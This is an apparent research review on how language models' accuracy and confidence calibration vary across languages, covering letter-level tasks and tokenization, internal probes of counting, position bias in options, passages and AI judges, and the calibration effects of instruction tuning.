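Readers relied more on the model in Japanese than in English at every level of certainty it expressed. They discounted its hedges, so more hedging didn't protect them. Someone who tested only English readers would have underestimated the risk in Japanese.

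GPT-4o's strong wording was about equally informative in all four languages, since its strongly worded answers were wrong roughly 7 to 8 percentage points less often than its answers to the same questions overall. Those answers were wrong more often outside English mostly because GPT-4o was less accurate there, as with LLaMA3's token probabilities.

Rathi and colleagues call the product in the last row the risk of overreliance. It combines reliance measured on geography trivia with errors on a different, academic test, and it leaves out how often strong wording occurs. With that frequency included, readers would rely on a strongly worded wrong answer in about 3% of all cases in English, 5% in German and at most 5% in Japanese, so German could be as risky as Japanese.

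The researchers had to prompt the models to express certainty because models rarely do so unasked. Readers tend to trust a plain statement even more than a strongly worded one, so ordinary use may be riskier than these figures suggest. The study covers only high-resource languages, partly because annotators for them were easier to find, and no comparable experiment seems to exist with readers of Hebrew or Arabic.

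## Tasks about letters and words

In accuracy tests on spelling questions, models often do best in Amharic, although its words take more tokens than words in English, Arabic or Hebrew. A tokenizer that suits a script badly should do the most harm to spelling questions, because they concern the text it splits. Models would then do best in English, worse in Arabic and Hebrew, and worst in Amharic, but the tests show a different order. Researchers have hardly measured confidence on these tasks, even in English.

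### Twelve tasks in eight languages

The broadest test is *EXECUTE*, which also supplied the earlier tokens-per-word figures for Arabic and Amharic. In two of its twelve tasks, the model spells out a word with spaces between the letters or joins spaced letters back into a word. The other ten tasks cover five operations, each applied to letters in a word and to words in a sentence: checking whether an item is present, inserting one, deleting one, replacing one and swapping two. For example, adding "b" after every "e" in "there" gives "thebreb".

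Edman and colleagues built the questions from simple English stories, which they translated by machine into the other seven languages. They kept the instructions in English and gave four worked examples in the tested language, so misunderstood Arabic instructions can't explain a low score in Arabic. They tested eleven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Hebrew is not among the languages, which leaves Arabic as the only one written from right to left. These are the average scores of five of the models, in percent:

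| Model | English | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 47.1 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9 | 51.0 | 52.1 | 43.8 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 56.4 | 96.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.1 | 52.1 | 47.2 | 43.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 77.3 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 86.2 | 74.4 |

Nine of the eleven models did better in Amharic than in English, and the two exceptions were Qwen models. Tokenizers split Arabic and Russian about equally, and scores in the two languages were within five points of each other for all seven models whose averages the paper reports. Reading direction therefore had little visible effect, as one would expect, because models receive the letters of right-to-left words in the order they are read.

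The averages hide large differences between tasks. Grouping the published scores by type gives the following figures, with Llama 3.3 70B before the slash and Qwen 2.5 32B after it:

| Language | Spelling (2 tasks) | Letters (5 tasks) | Words (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.6 / 98.9 | 44.2 / 49.0 | 96.5 / 96.9 |
| Russian | 91.4 / 91.6 | 35.2 / 42.2 | 91.1 / 92.1 |
| Arabic | 72.0 / 64.6 | 41.3 / 46.3 | 92.7 / 92.5 |
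| Amharic | 98.1 / 33.4 | 95.5 / 72.6 | 96.7 / 92.5 |

On the five letter tasks, Arabic is only about three points behind English, and both models do badly in both languages. Most of Arabic's deficit comes from the two spelling tasks, which account for two thirds of Qwen's gap between the languages.

One possible reason is that Arabic lacks the separate advantages of English and Amharic. English tokens are long, but they appear so often in training text that models have learned their spelling. Amharic characters mostly reach the model as bytes, so it has little spelling to memorise. Arabic tokens usually hold more than one letter, and models have had less text from which to learn those letters. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2025) found that letter skills appear suddenly and late in training, which would put less common tokens at a disadvantage. Hebrew would probably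 resemble Arabic in this respect, but nobody has tested the idea in either language.

Qwen's Amharic results don't fit this account. The 32B model spelled out only 14.3% of Amharic words correctly, yet it swapped two letters correctly 65.8% of the time, which requires locating both. Its trouble with spelling may come from having to write Amharic letters with spaces between them.

### Why an unfamiliar language can be easier

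Edman and colleagues suspect that models do well in Amharic because they are weak in the language. They suggest that models tend to produce real words and grammatical sentences, whereas most letter tasks require a string like "thebreb". A model that is weak in Amharic would be less likely to produce real Amharic words instead, so it could follow the instruction.

To test this, they ran Llama 3.3 on four more kinds of text. The first two were Tamazight, from North Africa, and Santali, from South Asia. Both have their own scripts, which rarely if ever appear in the model's training data and which it has to process as bytes. The third was English in cipher, with each Latin letter replaced by an Amharic one. The fourth was ordinary English split into single bytes, so that the model received each letter separately but could still recognise the words.

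| Text | Spelling | Letters | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 99.6 | 44.2 | 96.5 |
| English forced into bytes | 42.5 | 54.6 | 22.9 |
| English in Amharic letters | 100.0 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| Tamazight | 100.0 | 98.7 | 90.8 |
| Santali | 98.5 | 97.2 | 91.9 |

The cipher is the most informative control because the underlying words are still English. Accuracy on the letter tasks more than doubled once the model could no longer recognise those words. Splitting the text into single bytes without the cipher raised accuracy on these tasks by only about ten points and sharply reduced it on the word tasks. However, models almost never see English as single bytes, and Llama's output in this condition had random capitals, extra spaces and strings of repeated digits. Some of the low scores therefore reflect an input that the model was never trained to handle, and the experiment doesn't show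 exactly how much of the gain under the cipher comes from splitting and how much from unfamiliarity.

Models also handle meaningless strings better than words in other tests. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), the lowest score for spelling out real words was 51.7%, but no score for random strings was below 99%. Tokenizers also cut random strings into shorter pieces, so this result fits both explanations for any model that uses a tokenizer. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, asked two small models to reverse 100 words. Neither model got any right, and both kept writing the word forwards ("wheat" instead of "taehw"). The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of reversal, but a pull towards real words would produce the same mistake.

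The real-word explanation fits the extremes well but the middle poorly, so familiarity with a language can't be the only factor. Llama's letter scores are slightly lower in Arabic than in English, even though it is presumably much worse at Arabic and should therefore have a weaker bias and higher scores. The Hindi results are also hard to explain by familiarity alone, because Qwen 2.5 32B averages 84% on the five letter tasks in Hindi and 49% in English, while Llama 3.3 gets only 56% in Hindi.

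### Counting letters and finding them

*EXECUTE* mostly tests editing. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, asked about counts and positions, in English only. They drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large text collection and put four questions to seven models: how often a letter occurs, how many different letters there are, and where a given letter first and last occurs. The models had to reply with a number and nothing else. Accuracy in percent:

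| Model | Count a letter | Count different letters | Find first | Find last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 38.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.7 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.9 |
| Average of all seven | 77.3 | 48.0 | 43.6 | 32.4 |

Finding a letter was much harder than counting it, but the counting scores are probably inflated. Uzan and Pinter balanced word lengths but don't describe balancing the answers. A letter taken from a short word usually occurs only once, so a model that always answered "one" would do well. Mistral 7B seems to be such a model, since its accuracy fell steeply as the true count rose (a correlation of −0.53) and it was very poor at the other three tasks. An earlier paper, *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), tested eight models on 10,000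 words. It also traced errors mainly to repeated letters, and found no link between errors and how common the word or its tokens are.

Uzan and Pinter then correlated correctness with properties of each word. For GPT-4o, the number of tokens in the word had almost no correlation with correctness in counting a letter (0.01) or in finding its first or last occurrence (0.06 and 0.02). Correctness in counting correlated more strongly with the true count (−0.34) than with the length of the word (−0.10). In the position tasks, the strongest correlation was with the length of the token that contained the letter (−0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last), so letters seem to be harder to locate in long tokens.

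This result is clearest in GPT-4o, although the paper presents it as general. Averaged over the seven models, the letter's position correlated more strongly with correctness than token length did for first occurrences (−0.31 against −0.23), but token length correlated more strongly for last occurrences (−0.19 against −0.15). A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness.

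If the result carries over to other scripts, letter positions should be easier to find in text that is split into very short tokens. The average token in *EXECUTE* holds about three characters in English, two in Arabic and half of one in Amharic. For Hebrew, the difficulty would depend on the model's tokenizer. With an old tokenizer that gives every letter its own token, finding the third letter is nearly the same as finding the third token. A newer vocabulary that packs two or three Hebrew letters into each token would make the task harder, though ordinary Hebrew would take less computation to process.

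The closest test of this prediction is the letter-swapping task in *EXECUTE*, where Llama 3.3 scored 12.7% in English, 16.7% in Arabic and 93.7% in Amharic. The scores follow the predicted order, but the jump to Amharic is far too large for token length alone to explain. The prediction is also based on differences among English words, and those with short tokens tend to be unusual in other ways.

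Only a few studies of right-to-left languages are close to letter tasks, and none tests whether a chat model can locate a Hebrew letter. Gazit and colleagues trained a BERT-type Hebrew model, which labels text instead of conversing, with a tokenizer designed for interleaved roots and patterns. The model made over 20% fewer errors than the best existing model when marking which letters at the start of a word are prefixes, but the two were about equal at parsing whole sentences. This suggests that the choice of tokens can affect how well a model handles letters in Hebrew without affecting how well it handles grammar.

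*Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) traces errors in the spacing of Urdu compound words to each model's tokenizer vocabulary, because each model got its own fixed set of compounds wrong and wrote the rest correctly. *AraLingBench* (2025) tests over 30 models on Arabic skills including grammar, spelling and word formation, and finds that many still struggle with grammar and word formation. But its questions are about the rules of Arabic, and a model could know those well and still miscount letters.

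### Counts that disappear in the last layers

A model may compute the correct count and still give a wrong answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models unfinished English sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answers to their 10,000 prompts were split equally among one, two and three, so always answering "one" would score 33%. Most of the models scored close to that.

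The researchers then trained simple probes to read the count from the models' internal activations. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, on words outside their training data. Accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model must answer, so some of the information was lost between those two points. The probes could still read the count in earlier layers when the model's answer was wrong.

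To see what happened next, they used the logit lens, the method described earlier for reading a model's provisional output at each layer. They tracked the gap between the answer the model finally gave and the correct one:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

In questions that the models got wrong, this gap widened sharply in the last layers. The final layer of Qwen 2.5 3B raised the probability of its habitual answer, "one", by about 30%. In Llama 3.2 3B the rise was about 7%. Datta and colleagues call the parts responsible a negative circuit because those parts make the correct answer less likely. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters behaved the same way, as did instruction-tuned versions, which were still only about 40% accurate.

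This is good evidence that tokenization doesn't completely hide letters from models. It is weaker evidence that models have a circuit that counts, since a probe can find information that the model never uses. In a related result from *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025), Gemma 2 9B spelled out 97.4% of 814 single-token words but could not reliably say whether a word contained a given letter.

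Lists of words show the same pattern. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to count the items in bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time for lists of ten common English words but only 5% of the time for lists of eleven, when it usually answered "12". When the models were wrong, a probe could recover the true count in 85% to 96% of cases. Splitting items into more tokens didn't make the task harder. Every model was 7 to 24 points more accurate on random strings, which had about four times as many tokens per item, perhaps because they are easier to tell apart.

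Some of the lists were in Arabic, with the instruction in English. Ait Hou and colleagues pooled these with lists in Spanish, Russian and Chinese, so the paper gives no score for Arabic alone.

### Step-by-step reasoning and code

In most of these tests, the model must answer without writing out any steps. When Ait Hou and colleagues had three of their models write out the items before giving the total, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. Models trained to reason at length often do this without being told to.

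Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, compared such models with ordinary ones on practical tasks that depend on individual characters. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in much more than reasoning. The figures are the percentage of answers that were exactly right:

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 |
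| Mask the digits of sensitive numbers | 54 | 96 | 59 | 98 |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein codes | 77 | 85 | 32 | 97 |
| Restore text with misread characters | 70 | 77 | 79 | 91 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30 | 43 | 25 | 40 |

Reasoning nearly solved some of these tasks but used far more tokens. On the keystroke tasks, R1 used an average of 2,102 tokens, compared with 21 for V3. Hou and colleagues also ran OpenAI's o4-mini with a small and a large reasoning budget, and its accuracy at restoring misread text rose from 20% to 47% with the larger one. Beyond some point, more reasoning lowered accuracy. The low cipher scores for R1 and GPT-5 mostly reflect small errors, since their outputs were on average 96% similar to the correct text.

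Code is more dependable for simple counting. Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* describes an older version of ChatGPT that counted 56 "e"s in the opening sentence of the Declaration of Independence, which has 50, and then wrote a short program that worked.

Consumer products still made such mistakes in 2026. Rabe and colleagues note that many models now count the r's in "strawberry" correctly but that small variants of the question still cause errors. In June, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that Google's AI Overview repeatedly counted p's in "Google" and that ChatGPT miscounted the n's in the days of the week. These are anecdotes about products that may answer without much reasoning, so they don't show how often the strongest models make such errors. No systematic letter test of the flagship models of late 2026 seems to exist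 in any language, and none of the reasoning results above covers Hebrew or Arabic.

### What is known about confidence

No published study seems to report ECE, a Brier score or AUROC for letter or position tasks in Hebrew or Arabic. Even in English, the closest evidence comes from research on other topics.

In the list-counting study, Ait Hou and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 32B a list of eleven items, supplied the first digit of the answer, "1", and read the model's probabilities for the second. The model assigned 88.5% to the wrong digit, "2", and 11.1% to the right one. It counted only 5% of the eleven-item lists correctly, so if that reading is typical, it was overconfident by roughly 80 percentage points at this length. This result covers only one list length in one model, and the task involves counting words rather than letters.

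The same study allows a rough estimate of how well the model's activations could separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a system trusts an answer when the probe reads the same count and distrusts it otherwise. With only two levels of confidence, AUROC is the average of two shares: right answers that the system trusts and wrong answers that it distrusts. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe agreed with 95.4% of the right answers. It read the true count, and so disagreed with the model, in at least 85.1% of the wrong ones. The AUROC would therefore be at least

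$$\frac{95.4\% + 85.1\%}{2} \approx 90\%$$

and by the same calculation it would be between 91% and 98% in the other six models. The internal signal is strong, at least for lists of common English nouns like those the probe was trained on. A user who sees only "12" has no access to it.

Datta and colleagues come close to measuring confidence on questions about letters, since $\Delta_p$ uses the probability of the model's answer. But they report how the gap changes from layer to layer, not whether high probabilities go with right answers. They also found that Llama's answers spread almost evenly over one, two and three. This spread describes answers across many questions, so it doesn't show that the model was unsure of any one answer. A model could say "one" to a third of the questions, "two" to a third and "three" to the rest, with 95% confidence each time.

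Accuracy alone doesn't show how well calibrated a model is on these tasks. A model that always answers "one" to the balanced questions of Datta and colleagues has an ECE of zero if it reports 33% confidence and about 62% if it reports 95%. ECE also depends on how confidence is measured. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which doesn't cover letter tasks, the small model Gemma 3 4B was right 15.7% of the time, and its ECE was 49.7% with token probabilities and 78.3% with stated confidence. The paper found the worst failures where the token probabilities were spread out but the model still stated very high confidence.

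Accuracy does limit overconfidence, however, because overconfidence can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Across the twelve tasks of *EXECUTE*, Llama 3.3 can be overconfident by at most 3.6 points in Amharic, 24.8 in English and 32.2 in Arabic. For inserting letters, the limit is 2.2 points in Amharic, 86.5 in English and 82.2 in Arabic. So this model has the least room for overconfidence in the script with the worst tokenization, although it could still be underconfident there.

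Models might come near the limit in English and Arabic, but this is an inference from the real-word explanation and the list-counting result. If a model writes a familiar word because that word is probable, the wrong answer will tend to have a high token probability. However, the model might instead split its probability between the real word and the string that the instruction calls for, which would lower its confidence.

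The difference in calibration between Arabic and English probably depends on the task. If Llama 3.3 were equally confident in both languages, its overconfidence would be about 28 points higher in Arabic on the spelling tasks but only 3 points higher on the other letter tasks. On a test limited to counting or swapping letters, it could appear almost equally badly calibrated in both languages. There is no accuracy figure for Hebrew from which to make a similar estimate.

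Reasoning and code should reduce errors, but they make the remaining ones harder to detect from token probabilities. Once a model has written out its working, the final answer mostly repeats the last line, so its probability will be high even if the model dropped a letter at the start. The same is true when the model copies a program's output. If a counting program misses the final mem in *shalom* and returns zero, the model will probably repeat that answer with full confidence.

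## Where information and answer options stand in the prompt

The position of an answer option or a fact in the prompt can affect a model's answer, which researchers call position bias. A model may choose the right option when it comes first but miss it when it comes third, or overlook a fact because it is in the middle of a long prompt. The order of options or passages usually doesn't change the correct answer, so it shouldn't affect the model's accuracy or confidence.

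### How a preferred position distorts confidence

Suppose a model has no idea which of four options is right. Without position bias, it would give each one a probability of 25%. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, describe a simple kind of bias as a fixed amount added to the score of whichever option has a certain letter. If $s_i$ is the score that the option in position $i$ gets for its content, and $b_i$ is the model's preference for that position, the probability of choosing it is

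$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + b_j}}$$

If a model scores four options equally on content but adds 2.5 to the first option's score because of its position alone, it gives that option a probability of about 80%. When the right answers are spread evenly over the positions, the model is right 25% of the time and overconfident by about 55 percentage points. If every right answer came first, the same model would always be right and would look underconfident by about 20 points.

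Rotating the options through all four positions and averaging each option's probabilities brings every option back to 25%. Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026) tried this in *Bits or permutations?* on two small Qwen3 models with 1,200 English questions. Averaging lowered ECE from 18.2% to 3.2% in the smaller model and from 24.0% to 8.4% in the larger one. AUROC rose by only two or three points, so the main effect was on the level of confidence. But averaging lowers confidence whenever the four answers disagree, so a consistent preference for one position may not explain all of the improvement.

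The problem was clearest in the smaller model after Khan and colleagues compressed its weights to 4 bits each. The model then chose the first option 78% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 35%, but its mean confidence stayed at 68%.

Position also matters more when a model is less accurate, which complicates comparisons between languages. Ok and colleagues tested 41 models on 12 mostly English benchmarks and measured the share of questions on which a model's answer changed when the options were rotated. This share had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy. The changes were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, which supports a conjecture in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) that position bias appears mainly when a model is uncertain. A model is therefore probably more sensitive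 to option order in languages where it is less accurate, whatever the script.

A model can give the same wrong answer in every order, and in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), confidence on such questions stayed between 65% and 89%.

### Answer options in five languages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison across languages in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. For each question in MMMLU and its English original, MMLU, they moved the right option to A, B, C and D in turn and measured accuracy separately for each position. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points. The models had to think step by step before answering, but their built-in long reasoning, or "thinking mode", was off.

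| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.1 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 19.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.0 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.4 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 27.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.7 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
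| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

No model had a gap much above five points in English, but most had a larger one in another language, which testing only in English would have missed. Qwen3 30B had almost no gap in English but very large ones in Japanese and Arabic. Qwen3 32B had almost no gap in any language except Arabic, and GPT-5.2 had its only large gap in Chinese.

Arabic has the largest average gap, at 11.4 points, compared with 10.8 in Japanese, 9.5 in Chinese, 7.6 in Spanish and 3.5 in English. But Arabic ranks first only because of Qwen3 32B. Without that model, the Arabic average is 8.8 points, lower than in Japanese (11.8) or Chinese (10.4). The five Qwen3 models use the same tokenizer, yet their gaps in Arabic range from 1.3 to 29.5 points, so Arabic script and the way the tokenizer splits it are not enough to cause a large gap.

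Small differences in the table mean little. Li and colleagues used about 14,000 questions in English but only 1,425 in each of the other languages, and they give no error bars. If 15% of a model's answers switched between right and wrong at random when the options moved, the expected gap with 1,425 questions would be about 1.5 points even without position bias. DeepSeek-V4's gap is slightly larger in Arabic than in English, which could be noise, but the difference for Qwen3 32B is too large to be noise. The languages also aren't matched by accuracy, so part of the difference from English may reflect harder questions.

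The researchers compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers only in English, where adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the average gap from 8.0 to 3.5 points. The gap shrank in six of the eight models, stayed the same in GPT-5.2 and grew from 1.6 to 3.4 points in DeepSeek-V3.2. The gaps in Arabic and the other languages were measured only with step-by-step prompts, so the study doesn't show how large they would be with direct answers.

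Li and colleagues also conclude that models in thinking mode are nearly immune to position bias, but they tested this on only two models, both from DeepSeek. Thinking reduced the bias in DeepSeek-V3.2, while DeepSeek-V4 already had so little that it had little room to improve. In English, the order of options seems to have little effect on strong models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options changed the results on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for frontier models, and on 25% to 30% for small ones. Even in the small models, the changes showed no consistent preference for a position.

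Worked examples in the prompt can worsen position bias. With five examples and direct answers in English, the gap rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points in Qwen3 1.7B and from 8.6 to 19.8 in Qwen3 30B. Zhou and colleagues used a similar format for their multiple-choice tests, so position bias may have contributed to the ECE they measured.

Li and colleagues did not record confidence. If Qwen3 32B's mean confidence were the same wherever the correct answer appeared among the options, its overconfidence in Arabic would differ by 29.5 points between the positions where it was most and least accurate.

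### The position of a relevant passage

Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt, and the one with the answer may be anywhere in the list. Li and colleagues tested the effect of position with MLQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They gave each model 20 passages and put the relevant one in five different positions. The average gap between the best and worst positions was 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese, and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. With 500 questions per language, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3 points under the same assumption as before, so this test shows no clear difference between Arabic and Spanish.

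Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, measured the models' uncertainty as well as their accuracy. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on 2,000 questions in each of five languages, none of them written from right to left. The relevant passage came first, in the middle or last. Their measure of uncertainty, which they call entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer:

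$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_t$$

This makes $e^{-H}$ the geometric mean of the token probabilities, one of the confidence measures used for written answers. The published entropies are averages over many answers, so converting them gives only approximate confidence levels. These are the results for Llama, in percent, with the relevant passage first before the slash and last after it:

| Language | Accuracy | Approximate confidence |
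|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1 / 93.0 | 82 / 81 |
| Russian | 90.6 / 86.6 | 84 / 83 |
| German | 71.9 / 64.6 | 80 / 80 |
| Hindi | 72.9 / 64.4 | 79 / 76 |
| Vietnamese | 73.7 / 65.6 | 77 / 73 |

In German, Hindi and Vietnamese, Llama's accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points when the relevant passage moved from first to last, but its confidence fell by at most 4, so its overconfidence rose by about 5 to 7 points. The effect was much the same in Hindi, which has its own script, as in German and Vietnamese, which use Latin letters. Accuracy and confidence fell less in English and Russian, but those questions came from different datasets and were much easier for Llama, so the smaller drops don't show that it is less sensitive to position in those languages.

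Position bias also depends on the model. In all five languages, Llama was most accurate when the relevant passage came first, whereas Qwen usually did best when the passage came last. Qwen's accuracy varied less, by at most 3.4 points in any language.

Menschikov and colleagues conclude that low entropy doesn't fully correspond to high accuracy. In German and Hindi, Qwen was most accurate with the relevant passage last but had the lowest entropy with it first. These entropy differences are tiny, equivalent to about one point of confidence or less. In all five languages, Llama had its lowest entropy in the position where it was most accurate. This also counts against the paper's broader claim that entropy increases when the relevant passage is in a model's preferred position.

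The most striking mismatch between accuracy and entropy came from another version of the test, which gave every passage a relevance score of zero, including the one with the answer. With the relevant passage last, Llama's accuracy in Hindi was 3.8%, compared with 64.4% without scores, but its entropy was practically the same. The prompt told the model to reply that it had no answer if no passage scored high enough, so a confident refusal followed the instructions. Marking it wrong makes the model look worse calibrated than it was.

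In the same data, Qwen's confidence differed between scripts even though its accuracy was similar. Averaged over the three positions, without relevance scores, it was right 62% of the time in Hindi and 64% in German, but its confidence was about 92% and 89%, respectively. Llama was right 68% of the time in both languages and slightly less confident in Hindi. Qwen may be more confident in Hindi because its tokenizer splits Hindi into more pieces, many of them easy to predict. The Hindi test took Qwen 3.8 times as long as the German one, and Llama only 2.3 times as long, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

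### Models that judge two answers

Developers also use models as judges, which read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A judge with position bias may prefer an answer because it comes first. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested judges that can also see images. They translated questions and pairs of answers into 24 languages, including Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, and showed each pair in both orders. Their measure of position bias is the difference in accuracy between the two orders, in percentage points:

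| Model family | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 15.8 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 5.1 | 10.0 |

Average position bias was higher outside English in all three model families, and about twice as high in two of them. Models in the same family differed widely. Across all languages, position bias was 36.4 points in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model but only 2.5 in the 8-billion-parameter one. When the same models judged answers about charts, position bias was much lower, mostly between one and four points.

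The measure can miss some position bias. If the better answer came first in half of the original pairs, a judge that always chose the first answer would score 50% in both orders, and its measured bias would be zero. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by putting every correct option in the same position.

Laskar and colleagues did not measure the judges' confidence either. A judge's high confidence could reflect the order of the answers, especially in languages where position bias is larger.

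### Arabic and left-to-right languages

These studies can't show whether position bias is worse in Arabic than in a left-to-right language with a similar amount of training data. Li and colleagues included no such language, since Spanish, Chinese and Japanese all have more web text than Arabic. Menschikov and colleagues tested no right-to-left language, and Laskar and colleagues reported position bias only for English and for the other 24 languages combined.

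Their accuracy figures are broken down by language and show no general weakness in right-to-left languages. The largest Qwen3-VL judge was right 68.1% of the time in Arabic and Persian and 67.0% in Hebrew, close to its average of 68.8%. Its worst result was 62.0% in Kazakh, which is usually written from left to right in Cyrillic. But these figures average over both orders of the answers, so they could hide a difference in position bias.

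Writing direction itself is unlikely to matter to a text model, because the model receives the options of an Arabic question in reading order. Researchers could test this by using MLQA, which has questions in Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese, to compare languages in which a model is about equally accurate.

A multiple-choice version would also need a rule for which option letters count as answers. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026), the Arabic-centred model Jais chose option C for 60% of Arabic medical questions, but for only 29% when the program counted Latin letters and ignored Arabic ones.

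## Experiments on causes and remedies

To find out why a model's confidence is less reliable in some languages, some researchers have changed the model's training, or the way they read its confidence, and measured calibration before and after. Comparisons between languages can't show the cause, because languages differ in too many ways at once.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, one step in turning a base model that only continues text into an assistant, trains the model further on example requests with good replies. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models (Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) using three public sets of examples in high-resource languages. They tested the tuned models on GlobalMMLU, which has four options per question and covers 42 languages, and on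 MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options and covers 29. Each benchmark uses the same questions in every language. They scored each option and rescaled the scores to add up to one, so only the options received probability.

The table shows some of the GlobalMMLU results, in percent. Each cell lists the results for the base model, the model tuned on the OpenHermes dataset, and the model tuned on the same data with label smoothing, a remedy explained below, in that order.

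| Model | Language | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | English | 46.1 / 52.9 / 52.3 | 3.2 / 31.1 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Hebrew | 30.9 / 35.6 / 34.9 | 6.2 / 36.9 / 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Arabic | 32.9 / 37.6 / 36.9 | 5.5 / 35.4 / 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Amharic | 26.8 / 28.1 / 28.6 | 7.1 / 18.7 / 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 60.3 / 62.7 / 62.4 | 2.0 / 7.4 / 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hebrew | 39.2 / 39.5 / 39.3 | 2.8 / 6.6 / 3.6 |
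| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic | 45.3 / 45.9 / 44.6 | 2.5 / 8.4 / 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Amharic | 29.2 / 29.7 / 30.5 | 5.5 / 6.4 / 4.6 |

Tuning made Gemma slightly more accurate in Hebrew and far more confident. Its mean confidence was at most 37% before tuning, since mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the expected calibration error (ECE). After tuning it was about 72%, assuming Gemma was overconfident at every confidence level. Averaged over all 42 languages, Gemma's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2% and its ECE from 5.1% to 31.7%. Llama's accuracy hardly changed, and its ECE rose from 2.3% to 7.1%.

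Huang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that tuning worsens calibration in every language, with little or no gain in accuracy. On MMLU-ProX, tuning on OpenHermes raised Gemma's accuracy from 13.7% to 25.3%, and Mistral's average ECE fell slightly. Mistral's ECE in Hebrew on GlobalMMLU also fell, from 6.6% to 5.3%.

The damage had no simple relation to script. After tuning, Gemma's ECE was about the same in Czech (36.1%) and French (35.2%) as in Hebrew and Arabic, and it rose least in Amharic, the language that tokenizers split most heavily. It rose 28 points in English and 31 in Hebrew. Languages differed more when the researchers tuned Mistral on another dataset, Alpaca. Mistral's ECE was then 39.7% in Hebrew and 33.1% in Arabic, compared with 23.4% in English, but it was also 30.8% in Filipino, which uses Latin letters.

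The effect of tuning also depends on the measure of confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from five families in seven left-to-right languages. Tuning generally worsened the calibration of option probabilities and of agreement between samples, but improved their AUROC, which measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence became better calibrated. Tuning can therefore push a model's probabilities too high while improving this separation, and in that case lowering them all might be enough to correct them.

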